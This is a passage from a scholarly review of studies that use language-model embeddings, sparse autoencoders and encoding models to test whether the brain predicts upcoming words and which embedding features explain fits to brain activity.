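Goldstein and colleagues therefore looked for activity that reflected which word was coming. They fitted a separate regression at each moment before and after the start of a word, using that word's embedding as the features. They reasoned that if the embedding of "monkey" helps to predict brain activity half a second before anyone says "monkey", the brain must already represent something about the word.

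Static GloVe vectors predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, and GPT-2's contextual vectors predicted it up to four seconds before, though later papers usually give the figure as two seconds. The four-second result is weak evidence for prediction, because contextual vectors also reflect the words spoken four seconds earlier. The GloVe result avoids this problem because a static vector doesn't depend on the preceding words. The early effect was also stronger for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly.

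Goldstein and colleagues ran several controls to check whether the early effect arose only because neighbouring words are related. They replaced GloVe with arbitrary vectors, which identify each word but contain nothing about its meaning, and left out repeated word pairs. They also removed the previous word's information from the GloVe vectors. The early effect remained in every control.

Goldstein and colleagues' most persuasive test used words that GPT-2 guessed wrong. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2's top guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". For words like this, the embedding of the guess predicted brain activity before the word, and the embedding of the actual word predicted activity after it. They concluded that the early activity contains information about what listeners expect, even when they are wrong.

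### The same effects without a brain

Schönmann and colleagues first repeated the analysis with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity from outside the head. One dataset came from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 86,000 words. The other came from 27 people who each heard about 7,700 words. In both, a word's embedding predicted activity before the word began. In the Sherlock Holmes data, predictable words also had an advantage, averaging 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners during the periods when it was significant.

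They then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain recordings with data that cannot predict upcoming words. In one version, they used regression to predict the vectors of the words spoken at each earlier moment. In another, they predicted the sound of those words, measured as loudness and energy in eight frequency bands. A coming word's embedding predicted both. In natural speech, it also predicted them better when the coming word was predictable. The same was true of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

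The effects arise in a voice recording without any prediction because the words of a text depend on one another, so a later word carries information about earlier ones. For example, "Holmes" is a good clue that the previous word was "Sherlock".

A small calculation shows how this produces both effects. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and the numbers for neighbouring words, $x_{-1}$ and $x_0$, have a correlation of $\rho$. The brain responds only to the word it is hearing, so its activity during the earlier word, $y_{-1}$, has a correlation of $r$ with $x_{-1}$ and no other connection with $x_0$. Then

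$$\operatorname{corr}(x_0, y_{-1}) = \rho\, r.$$

If $r$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the coming word's embedding correlates at 0.06 with the activity before that word, even though this brain predicts nothing. Predictable words depend strongly on the words before them, so $\rho$ is usually larger for them. With $\rho = 0.5$, the correlation rises to 0.10, which makes it look as if the brain pre-activated the predictable word more strongly.

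### Why the corrections did not work

Leaving out repeated word pairs, such as "Sherlock Holmes" after its first appearance, doesn't remove the general patterns of English. Suppose "the lamp" appears once in the training data and "a lamp" once in the test data. Neither pair repeats, but a short, quiet word comes before "lamp" both times. A regression that has learned this from "the lamp" can predict the sound before "lamp" in the test data, even if the vector for "lamp" is just random numbers. Schönmann and colleagues removed about half of the words in the Sherlock Holmes dataset this way, and arbitrary vectors still predicted the sound before each word.

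Residualising is a more thorough correction. Schönmann and colleagues used a regression to predict each word's embedding from the previous word's, and kept only the remainder. As intended, the remainders no longer predicted the previous embeddings. But they still predicted the previous sounds, and in natural speech they predicted them better for predictable words.

This happens because the correction removes only what one embedding can predict linearly about the next. Suppose again that an embedding is a single number. The previous word is equally often A, B or C, with embeddings of −1, 0 and 1. A and C are long words and B is short. The next word has an embedding of 1 after A or C and 0 after B. The correlation between neighbouring embeddings is then zero, so residualising changes essentially nothing. But you can still tell from the next word's embedding whether the previous word was long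 or short. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but a long story has thousands of different words, and their sounds and the brain responses they cause are not weighted sums of those numbers.

A peer reviewer suggested removing the acoustic features from the brain data as well. Schönmann and colleagues replied that this would miss the point, because they use sound as an example of a signal that follows the words without predicting them and do not claim that it contaminates the recordings. The brain's response to the words, in whatever form, is another signal with the same dependencies.

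The test with wrong predictions has a similar weakness. GPT-2 computes its guess, "ocean", from "our story begins deep in the", so the guess depends on the preceding words, perhaps more closely than the actual next word does. If brain activity reflects those preceding words, the guess should predict brain activity well even if the listener is not guessing. One could check this by testing whether GPT-2's wrong guesses also predict the sound of the preceding words better than the actual next words do.

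### Whether the brain might still be predicting

Schönmann and colleagues conclude that brain activity before a word is ambiguous evidence of prediction, because the regression can exploit the same regularities that a predicting brain would use. Antonello (2026) calls this explanation the "mirage" pathway in a commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* Researchers still use the original interpretation. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, for example, includes prediction before word onset among the principles of language models for which researchers have begun to find neural correlates.

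One reviewer questioned this distinction, suggesting that because people learn the statistics of their language, prediction may be nothing more than sensitivity to the dependencies between words. Schönmann and colleagues answer that representing a stimulus differs from generating an expectation about it. A spectrogram of "Sherlock" contains information about "Holmes", in that an observer could use it to guess the next word, but the spectrogram itself doesn't generate an expectation.

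They propose that brain activity before a word should count as evidence for prediction only if it contains more information about that word than a passive signal such as the sound does. So far it hasn't met this standard. In the podcast, the coming word's embedding correlated more strongly with the preceding sound than Goldstein and colleagues had reported for the preceding brain activity.

This standard is too strict for comparing raw correlations, though, because the sound features contain no measurement noise and brain recordings contain a lot. If the brain's noise-free activity had a correlation of 0.40 with the coming word, twice the 0.20 found for the sound, a noise ceiling of 0.30 would reduce the measured correlation to 0.12. The brain would then fail the test despite containing more information about the word. A fairer test would correct for the noise ceiling first.

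Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested pre-activation in another way, using the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings. They fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the fit was best, and applied the same weights at other times. If the brain represents a coming word in the same form as a word it has heard, these weights should also predict activity before the word. They did so only in a narrow window just before it, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. Stimulus dependencies would produce this pattern, because a regression fitted to activity before "Holmes" would link that word to the brain's response to "Sherlock", which need not resemble its response to "Holmes".

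A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain might represent a prediction differently from a heard word. Before hearing "bread", for example, a listener might represent only that some kind of food is likely. The test rules out an early copy of the later response, but not a vaguer expectation.

Azizpour and colleagues replied with a second analysis, which does not require the two forms to match. They added the next word's embedding to a regression that already contained the current word's, and tested whether this improved the fit while people were hearing the current word. It made no improvement until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, roughly when the next word started. Adding the previous word's embedding improved the fit from the beginning.

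Azizpour and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2's vectors and with GloVe's, which contain no expectations about the next word. The GPT-2 result alone would be ambiguous, because the current word's vector already contains GPT-2's expectations about the next word, so the next word's vector might have little to add. The argument still depends on the absence of an effect, and a reviewer noted that the paper largely lacks significance tests and estimates of noise. For now, the result is evidence against detailed pre-activation of the next word in these recordings, but the analysis could have missed a small or imprecise expectation.

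### Adding future words to fMRI models

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, reported that future words improve predictions of fMRI activity in 304 people listening to stories. They added a "forecast window", made from the vectors of seven later words, to GPT-2's vector for the current word. The improvement was greatest, at 23% on average, when the window covered the second to the eighth word ahead. The eighth word comes about three seconds after the current one. The distance that improved predictions most was longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, which they interpret as a hierarchy of predictions.

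Dependencies between words in the text could explain much of this improvement. Later words usually continue the same topic, so they help to describe the passage the listener is hearing. GPT-2's contextual vector for the eighth word ahead also reflects the current word and everything in between, so the forecast window adds information about words the listener has already heard. Random vectors did not improve the fit, which rules out an effect of having more features but not an effect of this extra information.

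Caucheteux and colleagues also replaced the true future words with words that GPT-2 generated. The improvement was smaller but similar, so it doesn't require information about what the speaker said next. GPT-2 generates its words from the earlier ones, and a listener's expectations also depend on the past, so the improvement could reflect those expectations. But the generated words may just express the topic of the earlier words in a form that a linear regression can use more easily.

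The slow blood response measured by fMRI adds to the uncertainty. By the time the response to a word peaks, the listener has heard the next eight words. If the encoding model doesn't fully separate the overlapping responses, the overlap can look like prediction. Azizpour and colleagues found no such benefit from future words in faster recordings. They suggest that fMRI may instead pick up expectations about the general meaning of a passage, but this needs to be tested separately.

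### Good features from prediction training

Another argument that the brain predicts comes from Schrimpf and colleagues, who found that language models better at predicting the next word also fitted brain data better. They inferred that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. The correlation is disputed. Antonello and Huth (2024) found it in their own data, but argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that it does not support the inference.

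One study used each of 97 representations of language, taken from word embeddings, language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech or names, to predict the fMRI responses of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. How well a representation predicted the next word correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted brain activity.

Antonello and Huth then measured how general each representation was. For each one, they trained a small linear network to reduce GloVe vectors to the 20 numbers that best predicted it, then tested how well those numbers predicted the other representations. A translation model, for example, scores highly if its 20 numbers also predict grammar labels and word meanings. This score correlated at 0.864 with the fit to the brain, about the same as next-word prediction did.

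They also singled out the test of how well a representation predicted the internal vectors of an English-to-German translation model. Scores on this test correlated with the fit to the brain at 0.780. If the first correlation showed that the brain predicts the next word, this one would show that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, which none of them spoke fluently.

The alternative is that predicting text forces a network to learn about grammar, topic, reference and much else, because all of these affect the next word. The brain needs the same information to understand a story, whether or not it predicts the next word. Next-word prediction would then be one of several good ways to learn useful features.

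The three correlations don't establish this alternative. Generality and next-word prediction rise together, and the difference between 0.864 and 0.847 was not significant. Many of the 97 representations are also layers of the same few networks, so they aren't fully independent. But the German example does show that a strong correlation with brain fit is not enough to identify the brain's objective.

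Comparing layers tests this more directly. In GPT-2, the ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily and is highest in the last layers. If the fit came from next-word prediction, those layers should fit brain activity best, but the fit peaked 60–80% of the way up and then fell sharply. Antonello and Huth also put the ninth and twelfth (last) layers of the smallest GPT-2 into one regression, to check whether the last layer explained activity in some small area that the ninth missed. Including the last layer did not significantly improve the fit anywhere in the cortex.

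This makes it unlikely that any area large enough for fMRI to detect represents predictions in the form that GPT-2's last layer does. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because the last layer is used to choose among tens of thousands of specific tokens. A listener might instead expect a meaning or a type of word, which a middle layer could represent better. Antonello and Huth find this idea plausible but ask its supporters to say what result would count against it. Otherwise, they argue, almost any good fit could pass as evidence for prediction.

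### Abstraction before prediction

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) propose an alternative to next-word prediction as the explanation for why the middle layers fit best. They suggest that a network first builds an increasingly rich description of the text and then narrows it down to a prediction, and that the brain resembles the network at the end of the first phase.

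They measured richness by intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. A curled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but an ant on it can move in only two independent directions, so its intrinsic dimension is two. One can estimate the number from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in $I$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power $I$. If one has to go $\mu$ times as far to find twice as many neighbours, then $\mu^{I} = 2$, and

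$$I = \frac{\log 2}{\log \mu}.$$

$\mu$ is about 1.41 on a sheet but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, because much more space lies just beyond the nearest neighbours.

Cheng and Antonello applied a refined version of this method to three OPT models and one Pythia model, using brain recordings from three people who had each heard 20 hours of stories. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. The correlation across layers, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. They also estimated the error in predicting the next token separately for every layer. In the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, this error began to drop sharply at layer 17, where the brain fit peaked. In later layers, the brain fit declined as next-token prediction improved.

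High correlations across layers between intrinsic dimension and brain fit are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two smooth curves that peak in similar places will correlate strongly. The results from training are more informative. In the Pythia model, the peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain fit both developed during training and ended up at the same layer, so a layer's position in the network can't alone explain either peak. But in Pythia the transition from abstraction to prediction was more gradual, and one of the three measures of dimension showed no relation to brain fit.

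The two-phase account explains how training a network to predict the next word could produce features that fit brain data well, even if the brain does not share that objective. Training builds these features, but the network forms its predictions in later layers, which fit less well. Under this account, the brain could still use such features to make its own predictions.

### People's guesses and a model's

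Studies of prediction usually use a language model to estimate what listeners expect. Goldstein and colleagues checked these estimates by asking 50 people to guess every word of the podcast used in their study from the ten words before it. People were right 28% of the time on average, and how predictable a word was for them correlated at 0.79 with its probability in GPT-2.

*Humans diverge from language models when predicting spoken language* (Botch and Finn, 2024) found less agreement between people and models. Botch and Finn stopped "Where There's Smoke", the usual test story of the LeBel dataset, at selected content words and asked 300 people what came next. Half listened to the story and half read it at the same pace. Both groups guessed better than all nine language models, and the listeners did best. GPT2-XL's probabilities also matched the readers' guesses better than the listeners',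 perhaps because a speaker's tone and rhythm give clues that a transcript leaves out. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Botch and Finn left out the easily predicted function words and used a different measure of correlation. But if models miss some of what listeners expect, a model's surprisal is an imperfect test of whether brains predict.

Botch and Finn then tested the guesses on brain data. They fitted encoding models to ten other stories, using the actual words. For the test story, they replaced some of the words with guesses and computed GPT2-XL's vectors for those guesses in context. The listeners' guesses generally predicted brain activity with smaller errors than the model's guesses did, although the paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

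The better fit of the listeners' guesses may not mean that the brain was representing what people expected. Even when wrong, those guesses were closer in meaning than the model's to the word the speaker actually said. The people in the scanner heard that word, so a guess closer to it should predict their response better even if they had expected nothing. Comparing only human and model guesses that are equally far from the actual word would remove this advantage. The scanner data also average five hearings, so the people in the scanner may have been remembering the next word instead of predicting it.

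### Designs that could separate the accounts

To separate prediction from integration, researchers could compare words that have the same surprisal but differ in how easily people connect them with the context after hearing them. A region that responds to failed predictions should respond equally to all these words, while a region that integrates words with their context should respond more to the ones that are harder to connect. Researchers should estimate surprisal from people's guesses as well as from a model. Electrical or magnetic recordings would suit this experiment better than fMRI.

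To test whether brain activity before a word reflects prediction, Schönmann and colleagues suggest selecting moments when the stimulus itself gives little information about what comes next, or favours the opposite result. For example, their 27-person dataset used computer-generated speech, which the experimenters had altered to weaken the acoustic links between words. Predictable words had no advantage in the earlier sound and no reliable advantage in the earlier brain activity. An advantage in the brain activity alone would have been evidence for prediction, but an hour of recording per person may be too little to detect one.

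An experiment could also keep the words the same and change what listeners expect. Two groups might hear the same passage after different introductions, one that makes "loan" likely after "bank" and one that makes "erosion" likely. The sound just before the expected word would be the same for both groups, so it could not explain a difference in their brain activity. But the groups would remember different introductions, so the researchers would also need to show that the activity reflects the expected word and not just the topic.

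Azizpour and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues (2020) in which electrical brain activity just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun would refer to something animate. But there was a one-second pause before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they wouldn't during ordinary speech. Repeating the experiment without the pause would show whether the effect depends on the extra time.

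To support the argument from training objectives, researchers would have to compare networks that differ only in their objective. They could train the same architecture on the same text to predict the next word, fill in missing words or translate, and then compare versions whose features are equally general. If the next-word version still fitted the brain better, the general usefulness of its features could not fully explain the result.

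Even that would only be a correlation between a network and a brain. Antonello calls for experiments that intervene in the brain's activity. For example, researchers might briefly disrupt a language area just before a predictable word and measure how quickly the person understands it. If the person no longer understood predictable words faster than unpredictable ones, and disruption at other times did not have this effect, the activity before the word would be contributing to prediction.

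## Which information in the embeddings carries the fit

Antonello and Huth propose that next-word prediction teaches a network many useful features. If so, some of those features probably matter more than others for predicting brain activity, but a good score for the whole vector doesn't show which ones. Researchers have tried to identify the important ones by limiting what a network can learn from its training text, by altering the sentences it receives, and by splitting its vectors into features that people can name.

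### Training on meaning or grammar alone

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity*, trained a GloVe model and a GPT-2 model on each of three versions of a collection of novels. One was the full text. A semantic version kept only the content words, such as nouns and verbs. A syntactic version replaced every word with its grammatical properties, including its part of speech.

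The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier using the syntactic models' vectors identified grammatical categories with over 95% accuracy and categories of meaning with about 25% (chance was 16%). Using the semantic models' vectors, it identified categories of meaning with over 80% accuracy, but also grammatical categories with 45%. Meaning and grammar are hard to separate completely, because a vector that identifies the word "dog" also shows that the word is a noun.

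The brain data came from 51 people who listened to *The Little Prince*. Both kinds of vector improved predictions over a baseline of simple sound and word features, in largely the same frontal, temporal and parietal areas. The areas of greatest accuracy differed more, with syntactic vectors doing best in the upper and front parts of the temporal lobe and in parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, and semantic vectors in the posterior middle temporal gyrus and the angular gyrus.

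Pasquiou and colleagues measured the overlap by taking the best-predicted 10% of voxels for each kind of vector and dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. For GPT-2 the result was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right, so the two sets overlapped much less on the left. The broad overlap outside these sets is harder to interpret because the researchers scored the two kinds of vector separately rather than in a joint regression.

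### Altering the sentences

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, changed the input to GPT2-XL but not the network itself. Using the Pereira2018 reading data, they fitted the regression to vectors for the original sentences, then tested it with vectors for altered versions of the held-out sentences. The brain data always came from people reading the originals. If an alteration barely lowers the score, the regression made little use of what the alteration removed.

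| What GPT2-XL received | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| All the words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| A random sentence | 0.01 |
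| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing a sentence about beekeepers conserving plants lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing its content words lowered it by more than four fifths. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the fit depends mostly on the meanings of the content words and little on word order or function words.

The row for another sentence from the same passage gives reason for caution, though, because that sentence did as well as a paraphrase despite saying something different, mostly in different words. This is partly due to a flaw that the researchers point out. A test set often contained only one sentence from a passage, leaving nothing to exchange it with, so 54% of the sentences kept their own vectors. With two large folds instead of five, only 17% did, and the main pattern remained.

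The rest could come from the shuffled splits, which Hadidi and colleagues criticise. With such splits, vectors can score well merely by identifying the passage, and content words identify it much better than "in", "every" and "that". The splits may also explain why the score of 0.35 is above the estimated ceiling of 0.32.

One control analysis strengthens this suspicion. Kauf and colleagues also fitted the regression to altered sentences, with the earlier sentences of the passage, altered in the same way, as context. Even lists of random words then scored unexpectedly well. Random words have no connection with what people read, but the vectors for one passage share the same random context, so they can still show which sentences belong together. The researchers suspect an interaction between the context and the way they divided the data.

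The four versions of the analysis ranked the alterations similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84, but all four used shuffled splits. Feghhi and colleagues provide better evidence because they held out whole passages. They found that static word vectors accounted for far more of GPT2-XL's fit than sentence-structure features did. Word meaning is therefore probably the largest linguistic contribution to the fit in Pereira2018, although the percentages in the table are unreliable.

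The small effect of word order may not hold for other kinds of sentences. Given "beekeeper", "conserve" and "plants", a reader can work out who conserves what without knowing the order. Kauf and colleagues note that order might matter more in sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only the order shows who did what. With one brain measurement per sentence, the study also couldn't detect a response to grammar that starts and ends within the sentence.

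### How a sparse autoencoder works

Altering a sentence changes many properties of its vector at once. Inspecting the vector's entries one by one doesn't help much to separate these properties, because a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. A network can represent more properties than its vectors have entries by giving each property its own direction. Suppose a vector has two entries, and the network uses (1, 0) for food, (−0.5, 0.87) for people and (−0.5, −0.87) for places. The first entry changes with all three topics, so it doesn't represent any one of them. But if most words involve only one of the topics, a program can find the three directions from many example vectors.

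A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this. It takes a language model's vector $h$ and computes a much longer list of features $f$, then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the two matrices $W$ contain learned weights, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises

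$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the vector and the second is the sum of the feature values times a penalty. The penalty makes it costly to use many features at once. In the autoencoder that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained on GPT2-XL, about 50 of the 16,384 features are active at a time.

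Training the autoencoder uses text but no brain data. Afterwards, people name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In the autoencoder that Lepori and colleagues use, feature 79 responds to descriptions of places and scenes, and feature 40 to informal talk about emotions and relationships.

### Surprisal plus a few features

Lepori and colleagues took vectors of 2,304 numbers from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b and converted them into features with two ready-made autoencoders. The more successful one, a Matryoshka autoencoder, has about 32,000 features in five nested groups. The first 128 features must roughly reconstruct the vector on their own, and each later group reduces the remaining error. Early features therefore tend to be general and later ones increasingly specific.

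Every encoding model includes a sentence's average surprisal as a separate regressor. The language model computes surprisal after its last layer, so it may not correspond to any single feature from layer 12. Without this regressor, the fit might match a voxel that responds to difficult sentences with whichever features are common in them, such as one for technical vocabulary, and the feature's label would then be misleading. Including surprisal also allows a direct comparison between surprisal alone and surprisal plus features.

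The main brain data are the 7-tesla recordings of eight people listening to 200 sentences. For each voxel, a lasso regression selected features by penalising the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. A ridge regression then combined the selected features with surprisal, and the researchers scored it on held-out sentences. Shuffled splits are less of a concern here than in Pereira2018 because people heard the sentences in a mixed order.

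Earlier work on these recordings found that responses vary mainly along two dimensions: how difficult a sentence is and how abstract its meaning is. Lepori and colleagues picked 20 voxels per person at each end of each dimension. On average, 18 Matryoshka features per voxel, together with surprisal, predicted activity about as well as the original vectors did.

The small number of selected features is not very surprising, because lasso also reduced the original vectors to a comparable number of entries in the language regions, and 200 sentences are too few to support many more. The autoencoder's advantage is that its selected features can often be named.

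Surprisal alone predicted activity in the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences as well as surprisal combined with any set of features. Adding features clearly improved predictions for voxels tuned to abstract or concrete meaning. Feature 40, for emotions and relationships, raised predicted activity in 144 of the 160 voxels tuned to abstract meaning, and feature 79, for scenery, lowered it in 156.

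These names are more reliable for a group of voxels than for a single one. When the researchers split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each, how often each feature was selected across the abstract voxels correlated at 0.87 between the halves. For an individual abstract voxel, on average only 24% of the features selected in either half were selected in both.

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither difficulty nor abstractness. Most remained hard to predict, but the method also identified 32 that shared ten features related to people, relationships and pronouns. A search through 1,490 more such voxels found others with the same profile in five of the eight listeners. About 80% of them were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area linked to thinking about other people's thoughts, although the search had not used location. Lepori and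 colleagues had no separate test for that function, so they present the link as suggestive.

### Frontal and temporal regions

Within the language network, adding features to surprisal clearly improved the fit in the two temporal regions but did not significantly improve it in the middle frontal gyrus.

The features that predicted each region were nevertheless similar. Lepori and colleagues tested how well the features selected for one voxel predicted another, requiring each feature to keep the same direction of effect. The average score was 0.51 for voxels in the same region and 0.50 for voxels in different regions. Transfer was weaker between people (0.49) than within a person (0.61).

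Meaning doesn't account for all of the gain over surprisal. Two of the most common features, 44 and 71, respond mainly to the first token, so their averages are higher for sentences with fewer tokens. The sentences all have the same number of words, so extra tokens come from rare words that the tokenizer splits. These features therefore probably reflect word frequency, or some other kind of difficulty that average surprisal leaves out.

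In two other datasets, as in the first, features improved on surprisal least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal region. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences in a 3-tesla scanner. The other was an expanded version of Blank2014, with nine spoken stories of about five minutes each. For the stories, Lepori and colleagues gave the model 100 words of context, held out one story at a time and excluded the first 100 seconds of each from scoring.

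The story result matters most for natural speech because it shows that the effect isn't limited to isolated sentences. It can't confirm the tuning of single voxels, though, because the data were averages across listeners for five regions. The comparison was with surprisal alone, not with a baseline of word rate and position, so some of the improvement could come from timing, even though averaging the features within each two-second volume removes part of the link with word rate.

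Electrode recordings suggest that the regions may differ more than fMRI shows. Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, combined a sparse autoencoder with lasso to predict neural activity in people listening to a story. They found distinct sets of features for the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, and for the periods before and after a word began. With ordinary embedding entries, the regions and periods had looked alike. The electrode and fMRI results are compatible if the regions process similar information at different moments, because the slow blood response would merge those moments. As with other findings about activity before a word, the difference between the two periods doesn't by itself indicate prediction.

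### General and fine-grained features

The first 128 Matryoshka features make up 0.4% of all the features, but the regressions selected them far more often than expected from their number. Used alone, they predicted activity in the language regions better than all the other features combined. The story recordings showed the same bias toward these general features.

Most specific features are rarely active in 200 sentences, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it. Only 24% of the features in the last and largest group were active in any of the sentences, compared with 95% of the first 128. But that 24% is still 5,921 features, and the number of features active in at least 50 sentences was similar in all five groups (between 37 and 51).

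Lasso is also more likely to select useless features from a larger set, which lowers the score on new sentences. This happens because chance correlations can be stronger when there are more features. With 160 sentences for fitting, the strongest chance correlation between a voxel and 122 independent features would be about 0.22. Among the roughly 10,800 active features in the later groups, it would be about 0.32. The comparison between 128 features and all the rest is therefore somewhat unfair to the larger set, but more sentences would reduce the problem.

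Lepori and colleagues also note that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its average signal may follow only broad properties even if single neurons respond to specific ones. They reply that the success of the general features was not guaranteed, because a feature could be broad and still irrelevant to the brain. Their labels also depend on which features the autoencoder learned, and some of those features have no clear interpretation. The safest conclusion is that general features account for most of the fit that fMRI can detect with this amount of data.

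### Meaning features in longer stories

Guo and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the LeBel recordings, holding out whole stories. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT2-XL and Llama-3.1-8B into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other features. Two people checked a sample and changed 11% of the semantic labels. The semantic features alone reached 94% of the best accuracy and did better than random sets of features with the same total variance.

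This agrees with the sentence studies' emphasis on meaning. But syntactic features might also predict well on their own, because different kinds of feature overlap, so the contribution of other features isn't limited to the remaining 6%. The semantic group was also large, with about 6,700 features, so we can learn little from this result about how few features are enough.

Guo and colleagues then divided the semantic features into five kinds, including emotional, social and spatial. They used earlier studies to predict which parts of the language network each kind would fit best, and the observed pattern correlated with the predicted one at 0.72. One of those studies, the 2016 atlas by Huth and colleagues, also used *Moth* stories, so the agreement may partly reflect similar material.

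### Training on English, code or proteins

Another way to test what carries the fit is to train networks on something other than language. Parra trained five small GPT-2 models on English stories and five on each of four kinds of computer code. From most to least abstract, these were Python, C, assembly language and machine code. The C, assembly and machine code contained the same programs in different forms. If the fit came from learning abstract structure, it should have declined at each step from Python to machine code.

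They didn't do so in any of the 60 comparisons (12 layers in each of five sets of brain data). Seeing the words in training was not enough for a good fit either. The Python files contained 98% of the different words in Pereira2018, but training on them gave no clear benefit over random weights.

English training helped on the two sentence-reading datasets, but its small advantage over code on Blank2014, the only listening dataset, was not significant after correction. Another limitation is that training went through the heavily duplicated Python files almost seven times but covered only about a third of the assembly code.

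More surprisingly, it was hard to identify which features of the English text mattered. In one control, Parra replaced each content word in the training stories with an invented word, using the same replacement every time that word appeared. The score on Pereira2018 was 0.115, compared with 0.107 for ordinary stories. In another, Parra replaced content words with random words of the same part of speech, so that a network could no longer learn which words go together, such as honey and bees. The score fell by only 0.007, which was not significant. When Parra also shuffled the words within sentences, the score was still 0.096.

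This may be compatible with the importance of content words in the study by Kauf and colleagues, because the two experiments changed different things. Kauf and colleagues removed words from the test sentences, so the vectors no longer identified what people had read. Parra changed the networks' training text. Vectors can identify the words in a sentence even if the network never learned what those words mean. Identifying the words should help less when whole topics are held out, as in Parra's analysis, because fewer content words recur. Parra could also have missed a moderate effect of learned meaning, since there were only three networks per condition.

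*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used models trained on proteins as a control. Like BERT, these models had learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence, but their sequences were chains of amino acids. On 243 sentences from Pereira2018, the protein models reached at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, while the weakest text-trained model reached 0.23. Parra concludes that the fit is specific to human language.

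In both studies, training on other sequences was no substitute for training on language. But the protein models may have failed simply because their vocabularies consist mainly of letters for amino acids, so much of an English sentence may reach them as single letters or unknown symbols. In the code study, all the networks shared a tokenizer that could handle English, and even those with random weights reached a correlation of 0.064 on the same sentences. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.32 gives 0.20, close to the score of the weakest text model. The voxels and scoring differed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that using protein models as the baseline overstates the benefit of learning English.

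Parra also set the models' position vectors to zero, which lowered scores by up to 0.4, and interprets this as evidence that sentence structure matters. Kauf and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they scrambled the words. However, a model trained with position vectors may malfunction without them, which would also remove information about meaning from its embeddings. Scrambling the input is therefore the more selective test of word order.

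### Three languages and no clear hierarchy

If meaning and other general properties explain most of the fit, the choice of layer might matter less than many accounts assume. According to the hierarchical account, early layers correspond to areas that process sound, and later layers to areas that combine words into larger meanings. Binhuraib and colleagues found a pattern like this in the smallest GPT-2.

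Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for the information in the embeddings that carries the fit, using data from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. They divided the brain into 416 regions, held out one scanning run at a time and used a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT.

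Similar regions were predictable in all three languages, but they showed no consistent progression from early to late layers. Most pairs of layers differed significantly in only a small share of regions, and the maps of the best layer for each region did not match across languages. The vectors did change from layer to layer, but Yang and colleagues suggest that the layers preserve the information relevant to the brain. This would agree with the success of general features in the study by Lepori and colleagues, although neither study tracked the same features through successive layers.

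Context also mattered less than expected. FastText, whose embeddings are static, predicted activity at least as well as BERT's last layer, but the two models also differ in training text and vector length. Within BERT, on the English data, the last layer explained additional variance in 46 regions beyond the model's own static input vectors. The input vectors added nothing significant to the last layer in any region. Context therefore contributes to the fit, even though a good static model can match the total score.

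This partly conflicts with the earlier study by Pasquiou and colleagues, which trained the models on the same text and found that contextual models outperformed static ones on English recordings of the same book. The later study gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, so it could not use anything from earlier in the story. Context may also add less because the book's plot and grammar are simple.

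Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension followed the brain fit across BERT's layers. The result for intrinsic dimension differs from what Cheng and Antonello found in OPT models, so their account may not extend to models that use context from both sides of a word.

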